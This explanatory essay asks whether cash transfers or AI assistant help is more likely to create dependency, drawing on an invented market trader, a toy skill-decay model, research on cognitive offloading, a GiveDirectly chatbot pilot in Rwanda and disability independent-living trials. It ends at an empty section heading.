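# Money that funds effort and AI help that replaces it: which creates dependency?

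## Two kinds of help and four meanings of dependency

In debates about aid and welfare, dependency means that help has left people less willing or less able to manage without it. *Are cash transfers good for jobs?* (Gentilini, 2025) traces the worry about dependency back to the emperor Augustus, who was wary of giving Roman citizens money because he thought farm work would suffer. Much later, Jeremy Bentham and Thomas Malthus opposed transfers to the poor because they believed the transfers made working-age people dependent.

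The worry about dependency now extends to AI assistants, programs that take requests in ordinary language and can write a letter, work out a price or draw up a plan. Some users could not have done these jobs themselves, while others could have but preferred not to. With money, people can buy more, but they still have to decide what to buy and do something with it themselves. People disagree about whether this difference makes AI help more likely than money to create dependency, partly because the word "dependency" covers several conditions that need not occur together.

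### The market trader

In an invented example, a woman has sold rice, cooking oil and soap from a stall in a market town for ten years. She works about sixty hours a week and makes a profit of about a dollar an hour. She sets her own prices, bargains with three suppliers and has never written a business plan. A charity offers her one of two kinds of help. The first is a single payment of $1,000, sent to her phone, which she can spend as she likes. The second is a free AI assistant on the same phone that can write her business plan, set her prices and answer her suppliers.

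| Job | With the $1,000 | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | She works out what the money should go on, and whether to spend it on the stall at all | She describes the stall, reads the plan, and accepts it or asks for another |
| Pricing | As before, perhaps with more goods to price | She copies the figure from the phone, or overrules it |
| Suppliers | She bargains, now with cash in hand | She approves each reply, or lets it go out unread |
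| Capital | She has $1,000 more of it | As before; a plan for a second stall is no use until she can pay for one |
| Carrying stock and serving customers | As before | As before |

The cash leaves all the thinking to her, while the assistant does not relieve her shortage of money. But the contrast is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because she could spend part of the $1,000 on a bookkeeper who sets her prices, or ask the assistant to teach her how to write a plan instead of writing it for her.

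### What money changes

The $1,000 is an unconditional cash transfer, which is money given with no requirements on how recipients spend it or what they do. Recipients may still have to meet a targeting criterion, such as having fled their homes, according to *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), a guide from the CALP Network, an association of aid organisations. A conditional transfer requires recipients to do something for the money, such as attend a health centre.

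IOM, the UN's migration agency, distinguishes conditions from restrictions in its manual on cash aid. A condition is something people must do to receive help, while a restriction limits how they may use it. A voucher that buys only food is restricted even if nobody has to do anything to get it. Cash is always unrestricted, according to CALP Network's *Types of cash and voucher assistance (CVA)*, because recipients choose how to spend it. The distinction matters for any comparison with AI help because a donor who sets a condition makes some of the recipient's choices for her. If the charity required the trader to attend a bookkeeping class, nobody could attribute a later improvement in her bookkeeping to the money alone.

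Economists expect a gift of money to reduce work through the income effect, which is the change in how much people work because they have more money, with the reward for each hour unchanged. They reason that people value free time as well as goods, and a richer person can afford more of both. Suppose the trader is given $1,000 and still earns a dollar an hour at the stall. If she then cuts her week from sixty hours to fifty-four, the income effect is a reduction of six hours a week.

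But she may spend the money on a freezer and sell cold drinks, so that an hour now brings in $1.50. That gives her a reason to stay open longer, and her response to the higher hourly earnings is not part of the income effect. The money may also let her eat better and therefore work harder, or try a line of goods whose failure would once have ruined her. Her total hours reflect all these effects together, so even if she still works sixty hours a week, the income effect may have reduced her hours while something else raised them.

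### What an assistant changes

The assistant is an external aid that reduces the thinking a job requires. Psychologists call using such an aid cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives everyday examples, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. The trader has offloaded for years by writing her customers' debts in a notebook and adding up large orders on a calculator.

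An AI assistant can take over much more than that. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), older tools took over storage and calculation but left people to put the thought together, whereas generative AI, which produces text on request, does that too. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) adds planning and decision making to the list. For the trader, this is the difference between a calculator, which multiplies whatever she enters, and a program that recommends which goods to drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* leaves open whether this difference makes generative AI worse for its users than older tools were.

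How much she offloads depends on what she asks for. She could ask how traders work out a price that covers their costs and then do the sum herself, or she could ask what to charge for a litre of oil. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, call a request for the complete solution "answer offloading". They also borrow a distinction from older research on how learners seek help. Instrumental help is just enough to let someone carry on with the problem, while executive help hands over the solution. In their account, whether offloading does harm depends on whether people hand over the work that builds the skill. A trader who wants to sell oil loses little by using a calculator to multiply, but a child who is learning to multiply misses the practice.

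Deskilling is the loss of a skill because something else now does the work. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, attribute it mainly to reduced practice. *Brainrot* (2026) describes it as gradual, with no fixed point at which the skill is gone. The trader has priced goods for ten years. If the assistant prices them for the next three, she may become slower and less sure of herself long before she loses the ability entirely.

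A person can also fail to acquire a skill because help removes the practice that builds it. The trader has never written a business plan. If the assistant writes her first one and every later one, she doesn't lose a skill she had, but she never learns to write a plan. Natali and colleagues call this upskilling inhibition. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls it never-skilling and adds that doctors with long general experience can still be close to beginners at a particular kind of case. The same applies to traders, so one assistant might both erode the trader's skill at pricing and prevent her from ever learning to plan.

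It may be hard to notice that a skill never formed, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) conjectures about medical trainees, because a test that looks for decline from earlier competence will find none if the skill was never there. Loose use of terms adds to the difficulty. Maier and colleagues, for instance, use "deskilling" for both the erosion of existing skills and damage to the development of new ones.

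*AI In Dental Education* lists a further risk, mis-skilling, in which people learn faulty reasoning from wrong AI output they did not question. If the assistant's prices always leave out the cost of transport and the trader learns to leave it out too, her problem is not dependency, because she can keep making the mistake without the assistant.

### Four meanings of dependency

Even within humanitarian aid people use the word in several ways. Paul Harvey and Jeremy Lind distinguished four of them in a 2005 report, which ENN's *Dependency and Humanitarian Relief* summarises:

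- an expectation of continued help that undermines initiative
- damage to the local economy that keeps the need for relief going
- a feature of extreme poverty, with shame or defeat attached
- the reliance of governments, warring parties and aid agencies on relief resources.

That list suits food aid in a long war, but it doesn't list skill separately, and skill is a central worry about AI assistants. Comparing money with AI help therefore requires a different list: less effort, less skill, less choosing for oneself, and greater harm if help stops. All four are matters of degree. Humanitarian Practice Network's *In praise of dependency* notes that need also varies in intensity and over time.

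Less effort means that the trader tries less than she would have without the help. She might open the stall five days a week instead of six, or keep the same hours but give up sooner on a difficult sum. Persistence means continuing to try at a hard task, and some experimenters measure it by how often people skip problems. Counting her working hours would not detect a loss of persistence.

Less skill means that she can do less by herself, either because she has lost the skill (deskilling) or because she never acquired it. The measure is unaided performance, or how well she does the task once the assistance is gone. An experimenter can't judge this from her results while she still has the assistant, because her prices may be better than ever. The experiment therefore has to include a withdrawal phase, in which the experimenter takes the help away and measures its after-effects.

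The trader may make fewer choices for herself yet keep the formal say. If she taps to approve every price without looking at any of them, she has decided nothing, but an outsider who counted approvals would conclude that she was in full control. Cash seems to have the opposite effect, at least at first, because she now has to decide how to use $1,000 she did not have before.

How much the recipient would be harmed if help stopped depends more on her circumstances than on her character or abilities. It depends on what she has built on the help and what she could replace it with. Measuring the harm also requires a baseline. If the baseline is the day before the help ended, every useful gift creates dependency, because losing it leaves people worse off. It is more informative to compare her position after the help ends with where she would have been if it had never come.

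This kind of reliance can be reasonable. According to ENN's summary, Harvey and Lind argued that people whose lives are under acute threat should be able to depend on assistance, and that agencies should be concerned with making it reliable. The Humanitarian Practice Network article borrows the psychologist George Kelly's idea of dispersed dependencies, which is that everyone meets their needs by relying on a range of people and things. The trader already relies on three suppliers, and losing one would be a nuisance. If one assistant handled the plan, the prices and the letters, losing it would disrupt all of that work at once.

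A person can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose the $1,000 arrives every year, and the trader relies on it to rent a second stall and buy stock on credit. She works as hard as before, prices her own goods and makes her own decisions. Then the payments stop, she cannot pay the rent or the debt, and she loses both stalls. Her business could not survive the loss of the money, even though she was not dependent in effort, skill or choice.

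Now suppose she has the assistant instead, and after three years she is no longer good at pricing. If her sister can price the goods, or a similar assistant is available free, she loses only an afternoon when the service ends. Her skill has declined, but losing the help does her little harm. Or suppose she tells the assistant exactly what to say to each supplier and it drafts the messages. She spends less effort on writing, but she can still write as well as ever and still makes her own choices.

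The four can occur separately, but they may still influence one another. Less effort can mean less practice, which can reduce skill, and a trader with less skill has more to lose when the help ends. The influence may also go in the other direction. In the medical literature that Natali and colleagues reviewed, some writers treat over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling and others as its consequence.

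### Which evidence to consult

Studies of cash, or studies of offloading and automation, could help answer whether AI help makes people dependent. Researchers who study cash follow what people do after they receive money. Those who study offloading and automation, including in recent experiments with AI assistants, look at what happens to people when a tool or machine does part of their work. Which research is more useful may depend on whether dependency is defined in terms of effort, skill, choice or harm.

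Cash trials and AI trials reach different results, so the choice of studies matters. The kind of help may explain the difference, and so may the way researchers measure its effects. Economists who study transfers usually record employment, hours and earnings, while experimenters who study AI assistance often test what people can do without it. The trader could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

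There are three main positions. The first is that money leaves people to act while an AI assistant acts in their place, so studies of offloading and automation are a better guide than studies of cash, which have little to add. The second is that people who direct the help they receive are not dependent on it. A trader who gives the instructions and judges the results is still running her own business, even if an AI drafts her letters. The third is that the form of the help matters more than whether it is money or AI, so the relevant questions are whether an assistant supplies hints or finished answers, and whether money comes once or every month.

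## The case that money leaves people to act and AI help does not

Someone still has to decide how to use the thousand dollars on the trader's phone, act on that decision, and sell the oil. An AI assistant can do some of the deciding and acting itself. People who think AI help is more likely than cash to create dependency can base their argument on this difference.

The conversion of money into other things is central to the economist Amartya Sen's work. He distinguished people's resources from their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as eating well or getting around their town. The same resources give different people different capabilities. For example, someone who cannot walk needs more money than a neighbour to make the same journey. Sen was mainly concerned with how differences in disability, climate and public services affect this conversion. The argument about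 AI help borrows his distinction and adds a claim he wasn't making, that the work of conversion keeps people capable.

### The argument

1. Money produces a result only when someone chooses a use for it and acts on that choice.
2. AI help can supply the choosing and the acting.
3. People keep up a skill, and the habit of trying, by using them.
4. So AI help can erode skills and habits that money leaves in place.

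The conclusion is modest because it could be true even if AI help affected only some people this way and most users lost nothing. It also doesn't cover another kind of dependency, in which people are harmed more if the help stops. That can happen to someone who has kept up all her skills, as in the example of the trader's second stall.

Premise 2 depends on how much a helper can do. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), a blog post about living alongside a far more intelligent helper, Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that human helpers usually leave plenty undone. A friend who looks over the trader's accounts won't find every way to improve her week, so the trader can still gain by her own efforts. A much stronger helper might leave her nothing to gain. Yudkowsky warned that such help might be so thorough that results no longer depended on the recipient's choices, or seem so dependable that the recipient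 stopped trying. The second danger comes from what the trader believes about the help, so she could try less even on days when she doesn't open the assistant.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher gave a household example of how results can become disconnected from a person's choices. When his partner asks whether he has done the vacuuming, he proudly says yes, though his robot vacuum cleaner did it. He can take credit for buying the robot but hardly for the clean floor. Danaher thought that most assistants of the time saved people thinking but still left them to act on the advice. An assistant that changes the trader's prices and sends her messages by itself no longer leaves those actions to her.

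To support premise 3, defenders can use an argument that Danaher takes from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage* (2014). In the 1970s, psychologists discovered the generation effect, which is that people remember material better when they have to do more mental work to learn it. Later studies found the same for understanding and problem solving. Carr infers from these findings that a tool that removes the work will weaken memory and understanding.

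Danaher describes an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues that Carr cites in support. Participants solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river in as few trips as possible. One group's software showed which moves the rules allowed, and the other group's software gave no help. The prompted group was faster at first, but the unprompted group later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better after eight months. (Danaher's draft swaps the two groups in reporting the later results, but the study's subtitle, *Guidance Can be Counterproductive*, makes clear which group did better.) This is evidence that help can stop people from acquiring a skill. It is only weak evidence about deskilling, because participants had not spent years practising the puzzle, and it is not direct evidence about the habit of trying.

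Danaher also discusses David Krakauer's distinction between tools that train their users and tools that replace a skill. Skilled abacus users can calculate without the abacus because they can picture it. Relying on a calculator does not make people better at doing sums without it. Krakauer thinks AI assistants resemble the calculator. If he is right, the argument's conclusion follows easily, but an assistant that taught the trader to do her own pricing would be closer to the abacus.

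### Which parts of a job each kind of help takes over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that machines can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Suppose the trader's supplier raises the price of cooking oil and she has to work out what to charge. The table shows who does each part of that job if she has the cash, a hint from the assistant, a full answer, or an autonomous agent, a program that does the whole job without asking her at each step.

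| Stage | Cash | A hint | A full answer | An autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information: her costs and what other stalls charge | She does | She does, with a tip about what to look for | Shared: she types in some figures and the assistant looks up others | The agent |
| Analysing it: the full cost of a litre | She does | She does, following the tip | The assistant | The agent |
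| Deciding: the new price | She does | She does | The assistant proposes a price, which she accepts or overrules | The agent |
| Acting: changing the price list and telling customers | She does | She does | She does | The agent |

With cash, she still does every stage herself unless she spends some of it on a helper. A hint leaves her nearly as much to do, so the argument applies far more to full answers and agents than to AI help in general. With a full answer, she chooses how much of the deciding to do herself. If she accepts every figure without reading it, the only work left for her is changing the price list.

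The trader would still have work to do if she used an agent. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and can give them new things to coordinate. She would have to tell the agent when a delivery failed and notice when it posted a foolish price. This would give her practice, but mostly in supervising. Whether she keeps her skill at pricing depends on whether she has to work out a price herself to notice a bad one.

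### A model of how skill fades

A simple model can show how a small difference in practice each month might become a large difference in skill. It is an illustration, and the numbers do not come from data. Suppose that

next period's skill = 0.9 × present skill + 0.1 × effort

and that the trader's skill and effort at pricing both start at 1. In each period she loses a tenth of her skill, and practice puts some back. At full effort the gain equals the loss, so her skill stays at 1.

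Now suppose the $1,000 leads her to cut her effort by 5%, to 0.95. After one period her skill is 0.9 + 0.095, or 0.995. If the assistant does 80% of the work instead, her effort falls to 0.2 and her skill after one period is 0.9 + 0.02, or 0.92. The gap then widens:

| Periods | Skill with cash (effort 0.95) | Skill with AI (effort 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
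| 20 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Eventually | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Skill in this model always settles at the level of effort, so the final row repeats the assumptions about effort and cannot be evidence about whether AI help reduces practice more than cash does. If the trader used her money to hire a bookkeeper who did 80% of the pricing, her skill would follow the right-hand column. The 5% is also invented, and only transfer experiments can show how much recipients cut their work.

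The result depends on three further assumptions. The first is that only practice on the same task counts. If the trader responds to the cash by closing early on quiet afternoons, she works fewer hours but prices as many goods as before, so her skill at pricing should not fall. If she works out each price before comparing it with the assistant's, she gets nearly all the practice she had without the assistant.

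The model also rests on the assumption that the effort she saves goes nowhere useful. Danaher counters Carr with a remark by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who in 1911 compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. Suppose the trader puts the 0.8 of effort she saves into business planning, which she has never done, and the same formula applies. Her planning skill rises from 0 to 0.52 after ten periods, while her pricing skill falls to 0.48. The two always add up to 1, so if planning is worth as much to her as pricing, she loses nothing overall.

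Carr argues against Whitehead that relying on the tool weakens the faculties people would need for those more important thoughts. Danaher replies that Carr then has to show that the decline spreads beyond the task the tool took over. Carr and others have pointed to research suggesting that people who live among constant digital distractions find it harder to concentrate when they need to. Danaher thinks this makes the argument more challenging but doesn't settle it. The research is about distraction, and an assistant that sets the price of oil isn't obviously a distraction.

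Finally, in the model so far, the AI teaches her nothing. Suppose instead that it explains each price, and that following an explanation teaches her half as much as doing the work herself. The AI's 80% of the work then counts as 0.4 of effort, which brings her total to 0.6. Her skill is 0.74 after ten periods and settles at 0.6, three times the level without explanations.

The model takes effort as given, so it leaves out the habit of trying. If the assistant disappears after ten periods and the trader immediately returns to full effort, her skill climbs from 0.48 to 0.82 over the next ten. A trader who has lost the habit may not return to full effort, in which case her skill will recover more slowly or stay low.

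### When money does the acting

Premise 1 requires only that someone chooses and acts. The conclusion follows only if that person is the recipient, but money often pays for somebody else to do the work. The trader can hire a bookkeeper to set her prices. With enough money, she could stay at home and hire a manager to run the stall, and she would then get no practice at the work the manager did.

Money can also weaken effort when it doesn't pay someone else to do the task. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky's example of people who received too much help is the children of rich parents. They have things they could do, but with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund they have little need to do them. He cites no study and adds that not every such child turns out this way, but the example fits his worry about help that seems too dependable. It shows that the amount of money matters, though the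 objection may not apply to ordinary cash transfers, since a single payment of $1,000 to someone who earns a dollar an hour is far smaller than a trust fund.

The terms on which money is given also matter. Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AI that forecasts you will earn $999,750 if left alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. Although you earned nearly all of the million, your work made no difference to the total, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have forecast that and given you the full $1,000,000. Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, and you earn your $999,750 on top. You have received far more help, but every dollar you earned adds to what you have. Yudkowsky tentatively concludes that the larger gift interferes less with your life.

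The same contrast can arise with ordinary aid and no forecasting. The trader makes about $60 a week. Suppose one charity pays her a flat $10 a week and another promises to top up her profit to $70. At her present level of work, she ends up with $70 either way. If she shuts the stall for a week, she has $10 under the flat payment and $70 under the promise. If she works harder and makes $65, she has $75 under the flat payment and still only $70 under the promise. Both charities give her money, but the top-up removes the link between her effort and her income until she can make more than $70 by herself. Defenders of the argument should therefore claim only that fixed sums of money leave people to act.

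Yudkowsky suggested helping people safely by giving them a better world with stable rules they could understand and use for their own purposes. A fixed payment announced in advance is somewhat like this. An assistant that adapts to whatever the trader asks is closer to the attentive helper he worried about.

### Options that do harm

The $1,000 and the assistant could each make the trader worse off, even though defenders of both can point out that she doesn't have to use them. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that extra options can harm real people because comparing them takes effort and people may regret the ones they pass up. He reports that people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. A diner who chooses from fourteen desserts gives up thirteen of them, and may enjoy the meal less than one who chose from two.

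If this is right, money could do harm just by widening what the trader can buy, but the evidence is weak. Danaher calls the research on excessive choice mixed, and a commenter on *Harmful Options* pointed to work that found no significant effect. Danaher adds that when people do have too many options, an assistant could help by narrowing them down. On this point, AI help might be better for the trader than cash alone.

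Another example in the same post fits AI help better than cash. Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with an always-visible side corridor that leads past every enemy straight to the goal, with all the rewards included. He suggests that the corridor would spoil the game even for players who never used it, because they would always know there was an easier way. The trader who has resolved to price her own goods is in a similar position, since the assistant is on her phone each time she does a sum. Cash offers fewer such shortcuts because each one costs money, and the money runs out.

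But the trader prices oil to make a living, not as a game, and she may be delighted to find a shortcut. Yudkowsky's example is persuasive for activities that people value for their own sake. For other work, a shortcut does harm only if the trader takes it so often that she loses a skill she still needs.

### Is a lost skill always a loss?

Danaher's main objection to Carr is that losing a skill isn't bad in itself. Danaher was never good at tracking his spending and found it boring. Then his bank began to sort his purchases automatically and suggest budgets. He no longer tries to keep a mental tally, so he has probably become worse at it, but he saves more each month. He thinks people should avoid AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the decline in skill would probably be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. He also thinks they should consider how likely they are to lose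 access to the help. In his view, complete disconnection is rare, so people may waste effort preparing for it.

Pricing is a harder case for Danaher than household budgeting. He thought he could safely hand over his budget partly because nobody pays him to do it or relies on him for it. The trader's income depends on her prices, and she could lose the assistant if, for example, her phone breaks. By his test, she has reason to keep up her pricing skill, even if she has no reason to keep writing her letters by hand.

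Danaher also mentions research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who argue that being short of money takes up so much attention that people think less well about other things. He suggests that an assistant could carry some of that burden and leave people better able to deal with the shortage. The model of fading skill leaves out this benefit. But cash may help the trader more, because it reduces the shortage itself.

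Some writers object to people losing skills even when the loss does them no practical harm. University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) draws on Aristotle, Kant and Mill to support a duty to develop one's faculties, and raises the worry that AI tools will replace that development. Yudkowsky's *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008), according to a summary on the forum LessWrong, contrasts modern people with hunter-gatherers who strung their own bows and wove their own baskets. Yudkowsky accepts that civilisation now depends on specialisation, but hopes that a richer future would let people acquire new strengths of their own. One commenter on the summary asked whether readers would want to make their own tools when they could buy them from an expert and get on with their lives.

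The commenter's question is awkward for anyone who uses this ideal to favour cash over AI, because people usually rely on skills they don't have by paying for them. The trader's customers buy soap because they would rather not make it, and nobody thinks they have neglected their faculties. A defender of the argument has to explain which skills people ought to keep, and the difference between money and AI doesn't explain that.

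### The defenders' reply

Defenders can concede that money sometimes pays for other people's choices and actions, but argue that this is expensive. Suppose a bookkeeper charges the trader a dollar an hour and works ten hours a week. The $1,000 would last 100 weeks and leave nothing for stock, so she has a strong reason to do most of the work herself and save the money for things she can't do. A free assistant gives her no such reason. It is available at any hour and can help with prices, letters and business plans, whereas each extra task for the bookkeeper would add to the bill.

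This reply changes premise 1 from a claim about what money is to a claim about what it costs to hand over a task. Someone given a modest, fixed sum still does most tasks herself because she can't afford to pay others to do them all. The revised premise is easier to defend, but it no longer separates money from AI in every case. A very large gift would let her pay others to do most of her tasks, and charging for the assistant would limit how many she handed to it. If the trader had to pay a dollar, an hour's profit, for every price the assistant set, she would probably keep setting most of them herself.

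## The case that help a person directs is not dependence

If the trader hired a bookkeeper, people would probably think her business was doing well, not that she had become dependent. Reactions like this are the starting point for two arguments against the idea that people are independent only when they do things themselves. The first is that access to an AI assistant is a resource like money, which people can use as they see fit. The second, which comes from the disability rights movement, is that people are independent when they control the help they get, whoever does the work.

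### AI access as a resource

Suppose the trader spends five hours a week writing to suppliers. With an extra $5 a week, she could pay a letter writer a dollar an hour to do it and spend half an hour telling him what to write. A free assistant could produce the same letters from the same half-hour of instructions. Either way, she gains four and a half hours for the stall, worth $4.50 at her usual dollar an hour. Defenders of AI help can ask why only the assistant should count as creating dependency, since she stops writing her own letters in both cases.

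These defenders care more that she chooses what to use the help for. Many people favour cash for the same reason. Caitlin Tulloch is research director at GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty. At a panel that Asterisk Magazine co-hosted in October 2025, she described an anti-poverty programme that gave people assets and training as well as cash, and that failed in one country because the chickens died. She concluded that making such decisions for people is risky. GiveDirectly's chief executive, Nick Allardice, asked which institution anyone would trust to work out exactly what they needed to learn. An assistant that answers any question, rather than only questions about chickens, leaves these decisions to the recipient, much as cash does.

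Saffron Huang, who studies the social effects of AI at Anthropic, told the same panel that she would rather spread skills and productive assets widely than leave a few people to own the assets and pay everyone else an income. She imagined people running small businesses with AI agents. If Huang is right, the trader's assistant is more like a freezer she uses to earn a living than like a servant.

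The comparison with money is imperfect. The trader can't exchange her access to AI for rice, so in that respect it resembles a voucher. A provider can also close the service or start charging for it, whereas nobody can take back $1,000 she has already spent on stock. And people can lose a skill through help they freely chose, just as they can become unfit by choosing to drive everywhere. The resource argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks using AI is itself a failure of independence, but it doesn't show that using AI has no downsides.

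### Cash and a chatbot in Rwanda

GiveDirectly gave people in rural Rwanda both one-time transfers of about $1,000 and access to a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. They did not have to use the chatbot to get the money. According to GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026), recipients could ask it about almost anything, although it responded to questions on dangerous topics only by telling them to ring a call centre.

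Between November 2025 and April 2026, the charity counted 21,169 interactions from 832 recipients, about 25 each or roughly one a week. The count includes photos, voice notes and menu taps, so recipients asked fewer questions than that. It is also unclear how many people ignored the offer, because the charity's own page counts 832 users, while GiveDirectly wrote in a forum post that 832 people were offered access.

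People asked the chatbot about the programme, spending plans and business ideas, as staff had expected. One recipient asked which business had quick profits, and another how to buy livestock without being cheated. People also asked why a child coughed at night, what to do about conflict with a spouse, and how many of their neighbours they should be wary of. Some used the chatbot late in the evening, when formal services were closed. Most of the published questions ask for information or advice, although someone who asks which business to start may be close to handing over the decision. The examples can't show how often people did this or whether they followed the answers.

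GiveDirectly's working hypothesis is that cash and information are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who has the other. Suppose the $1,000 alone would raise the trader's profit by $5 a week, and the assistant alone by $1. If the two together raise it by $9, they are complements, because $9 is more than $5 plus $1. If together they raise it by only $5.50, each is worth less to someone who has the other. The hypothesis is plausible for a project like the trader's second stall, which needs both a plan and money.

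The pilot can't test the hypothesis because it measured use, not effects. When a reader asked about outcomes, GiveDirectly replied that this phase had assessed uptake and usability, and that a comparison of cash alone with cash plus the chatbot would come later. Its account of the pilot includes a farmer, Latifah, who invested $300 in her farm and raised her profits from $5 to $30 a week. She had money, a smartphone and the chatbot, so we can't tell which of them caused the increase. Higher profits also wouldn't show whether she could manage without the chatbot.

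### Independence as control

Many disabled people can't avoid relying on others for everyday tasks, so activists among them developed a different account of independence. *It's MY life* (Bracking and Cowan, 1998), a guide from a project in Gateshead, England, describes their movement's early growth in Berkeley, California, where disabled students used assistants and won the right to go on living in the community after their studies. The guide quotes the writer Simon Brisenden, who held that "independent people have control over their lives, not that they perform every task themselves".

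Ratzka (1989), in *Personal Assistance*, made the case at greater length to a conference of people who, like him, used assistants. He pointed out that everyone uses assistance. People take their cars to a mechanic because they lack the knowledge or time to repair them, and a factory owner who tried to do every job would soon be exhausted or out of business. In his view, disabled people who use assistants delegate in the same way, handing over what they can't do, or do badly, and keeping their energy for what they do well. The assistance is "personal" because the user decides which tasks to hand over, to whom, and when and how the assistant should do them.

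Ratzka called the alternative "false independence". He described people who take all morning to wash, dress and clean without help, then have to rest all day so they can get themselves to bed. They may have no job and no time for politics, but they are proud of managing alone. He thought rehabilitation professionals had taught them to want this.

The sociologist Irving Zola, who had a mobility problem, made a similar complaint in *The Independent Living Movement* (1988). He recalled that once people like him had managed to climb a flight of stairs, professionals told them they must always climb stairs to keep up their strength and independence. This is the argument from practice, applied to muscles instead of pricing. Zola objected to other people defining independence for him, and someone can share that objection while accepting that unused muscles weaken. Ratzka added that too much exertion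 could do permanent damage.

The difference affects what counts as success. The US National Council on Independent Living contrasts a rehabilitation model, which aims for as much self-care as possible, with an independent living model, which treats dependence on professionals and family as part of the problem. But Ratzka (2003) wrote in *What is Independent Living* that disabled people were not asking to do everything by themselves. They wanted the same choices and control in everyday life that other people have.

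Control in this sense is a demanding standard. In his 1989 paper, Ratzka wrote that a service can be an institution even when it sends workers to people's homes, and he listed the features that make it one: other people choose the helpers, help comes only at certain hours or places, users can't change the rules, and they have to fit their needs to the scheme. The Rwandan chatbot does well on part of this list, since it is available at any hour and recipients choose what to ask. But it does badly on the rest, because GiveDirectly sets the rules and monitors the conversations, and recipients have to put up with unreliable Kinyarwanda and answers based on better information about the capital than about their villages. Recipients have more control over the $1,000, because they can pay another adviser if one is no good.

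The movement's argument also doesn't cover every use of AI. A personal assistant who dresses someone carries out that person's decision about what to wear, but an AI assistant can make the decision too. If the trader decides to reject a supplier's offer and has the assistant write a polite refusal, she is delegating in Ratzka's sense. But if the assistant decides to reject the offer and she never looks, her position is closer to what Bracking and Cowan call care, in which the carer decides what needs doing and when. By this standard, whether she is dependent can change from one letter to the next.

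### The Cash and Counseling trials

The Cash and Counseling trials in Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida tested what happens when disabled people take charge of their helpers. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, traditionally paid agencies to send workers to help people with tasks such as washing and dressing. The agencies chose the workers and set the schedules. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers either to this service or to the offer of a monthly allowance to hire their own helpers.

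*Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being* (Carlson, Dale and colleagues, 2005) reports the results of the trials, which enrolled 5,581 adults between December 1998 and July 2002. Interviewers reached 4,751 of them, or someone answering for them, about nine months later. The median allowance was $313 a month in Arkansas, $829 in Florida and $1,097 in New Jersey.

The allowance came with conditions. Recipients had to write a spending plan and could buy only things related to their disability, though the states applied this rule flexibly and allowed washing machines, for example. Counsellors advised them on hiring and checked how they used the money. Anyone who could not manage alone, or did not want to, could appoint a representative such as a relative.

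The table gives percentages, first for the group offered the allowance and then for the agency group. Daily living covers eating, dressing, bathing, using the toilet and getting in and out of bed. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Group | Very satisfied with care arrangements | Unmet need for help with daily living | Fell in the past month |
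|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, under 65 | 71 v. 42 | 26 v. 41 | 28 v. 29* |
| New Jersey, under 65 | 52 v. 35 | 46 v. 55 | 19 v. 28 |
| Florida, under 60 | 68 v. 48 | 27 v. 34 | 15 v. 18* |
| Arkansas, 65 and over | 68 v. 54 | 36 v. 37* | 19 v. 19* |
| New Jersey, 65 and over | 57 v. 37 | 44 v. 58 | 13 v. 20 |
| Florida, 60 and over | 50 v. 47* | 43 v. 47* | 18 v. 20* |

People offered the allowance were also more likely to be very satisfied with how they were spending their lives, in every state and age group. Among younger adults in Arkansas, 43% were very satisfied, compared with 23% of the agency group. Carlson and colleagues found no measure of injury or ill health on which the allowance group did significantly worse, though critics had feared that untrained helpers would endanger people. However, a slightly smaller share of Florida's younger allowance group was still living in the community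 after nine months (97%, compared with 99% of the agency group). The others had died or were in a hospital or nursing home.

Only 39% of the older Floridians still living in the community were receiving the allowance at nine months, which helps explain the weak results for that group. Carlson and colleagues compared everyone offered the allowance with everyone who was not, so their figures probably understate its effect on the people who received it.

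In these trials, helpers did the tasks in both groups, so the allowance should not have made people more independent in the sense of doing things unaided. It let them choose the helper, the hours and the way of working themselves, and people reported being better off when they had that choice.

But the groups differed in more than control. Among younger adults in Arkansas, 95% of the allowance group had some paid help, compared with 68% of the agency group. Recipients often hired relatives, and may have valued a daughter's care more than being in charge. Representatives often made the decisions, especially for younger adults in Florida, most of whom had developmental disabilities. People who had hoped for the allowance but didn't get it may have exaggerated their dissatisfaction.

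More hours of help can't explain all the benefit, though. Younger adults in Arkansas averaged about 23 paid hours a fortnight in both groups. The allowance group received 23 fewer hours in total, because they had less unpaid help, yet reported fewer unmet needs. That fits the view that help is worth more to people who can arrange it to suit themselves.

The model has since spread. *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* (Mahoney and Putnam, 2019) reports that more than 1.1 million people in the United States were managing their own services by 2019. Still, the original trials are evidence about choice and satisfaction, not skill. The researchers did not test what people could do unaided or withdraw the allowance to see what would happen.

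### Tools as parts of thinking

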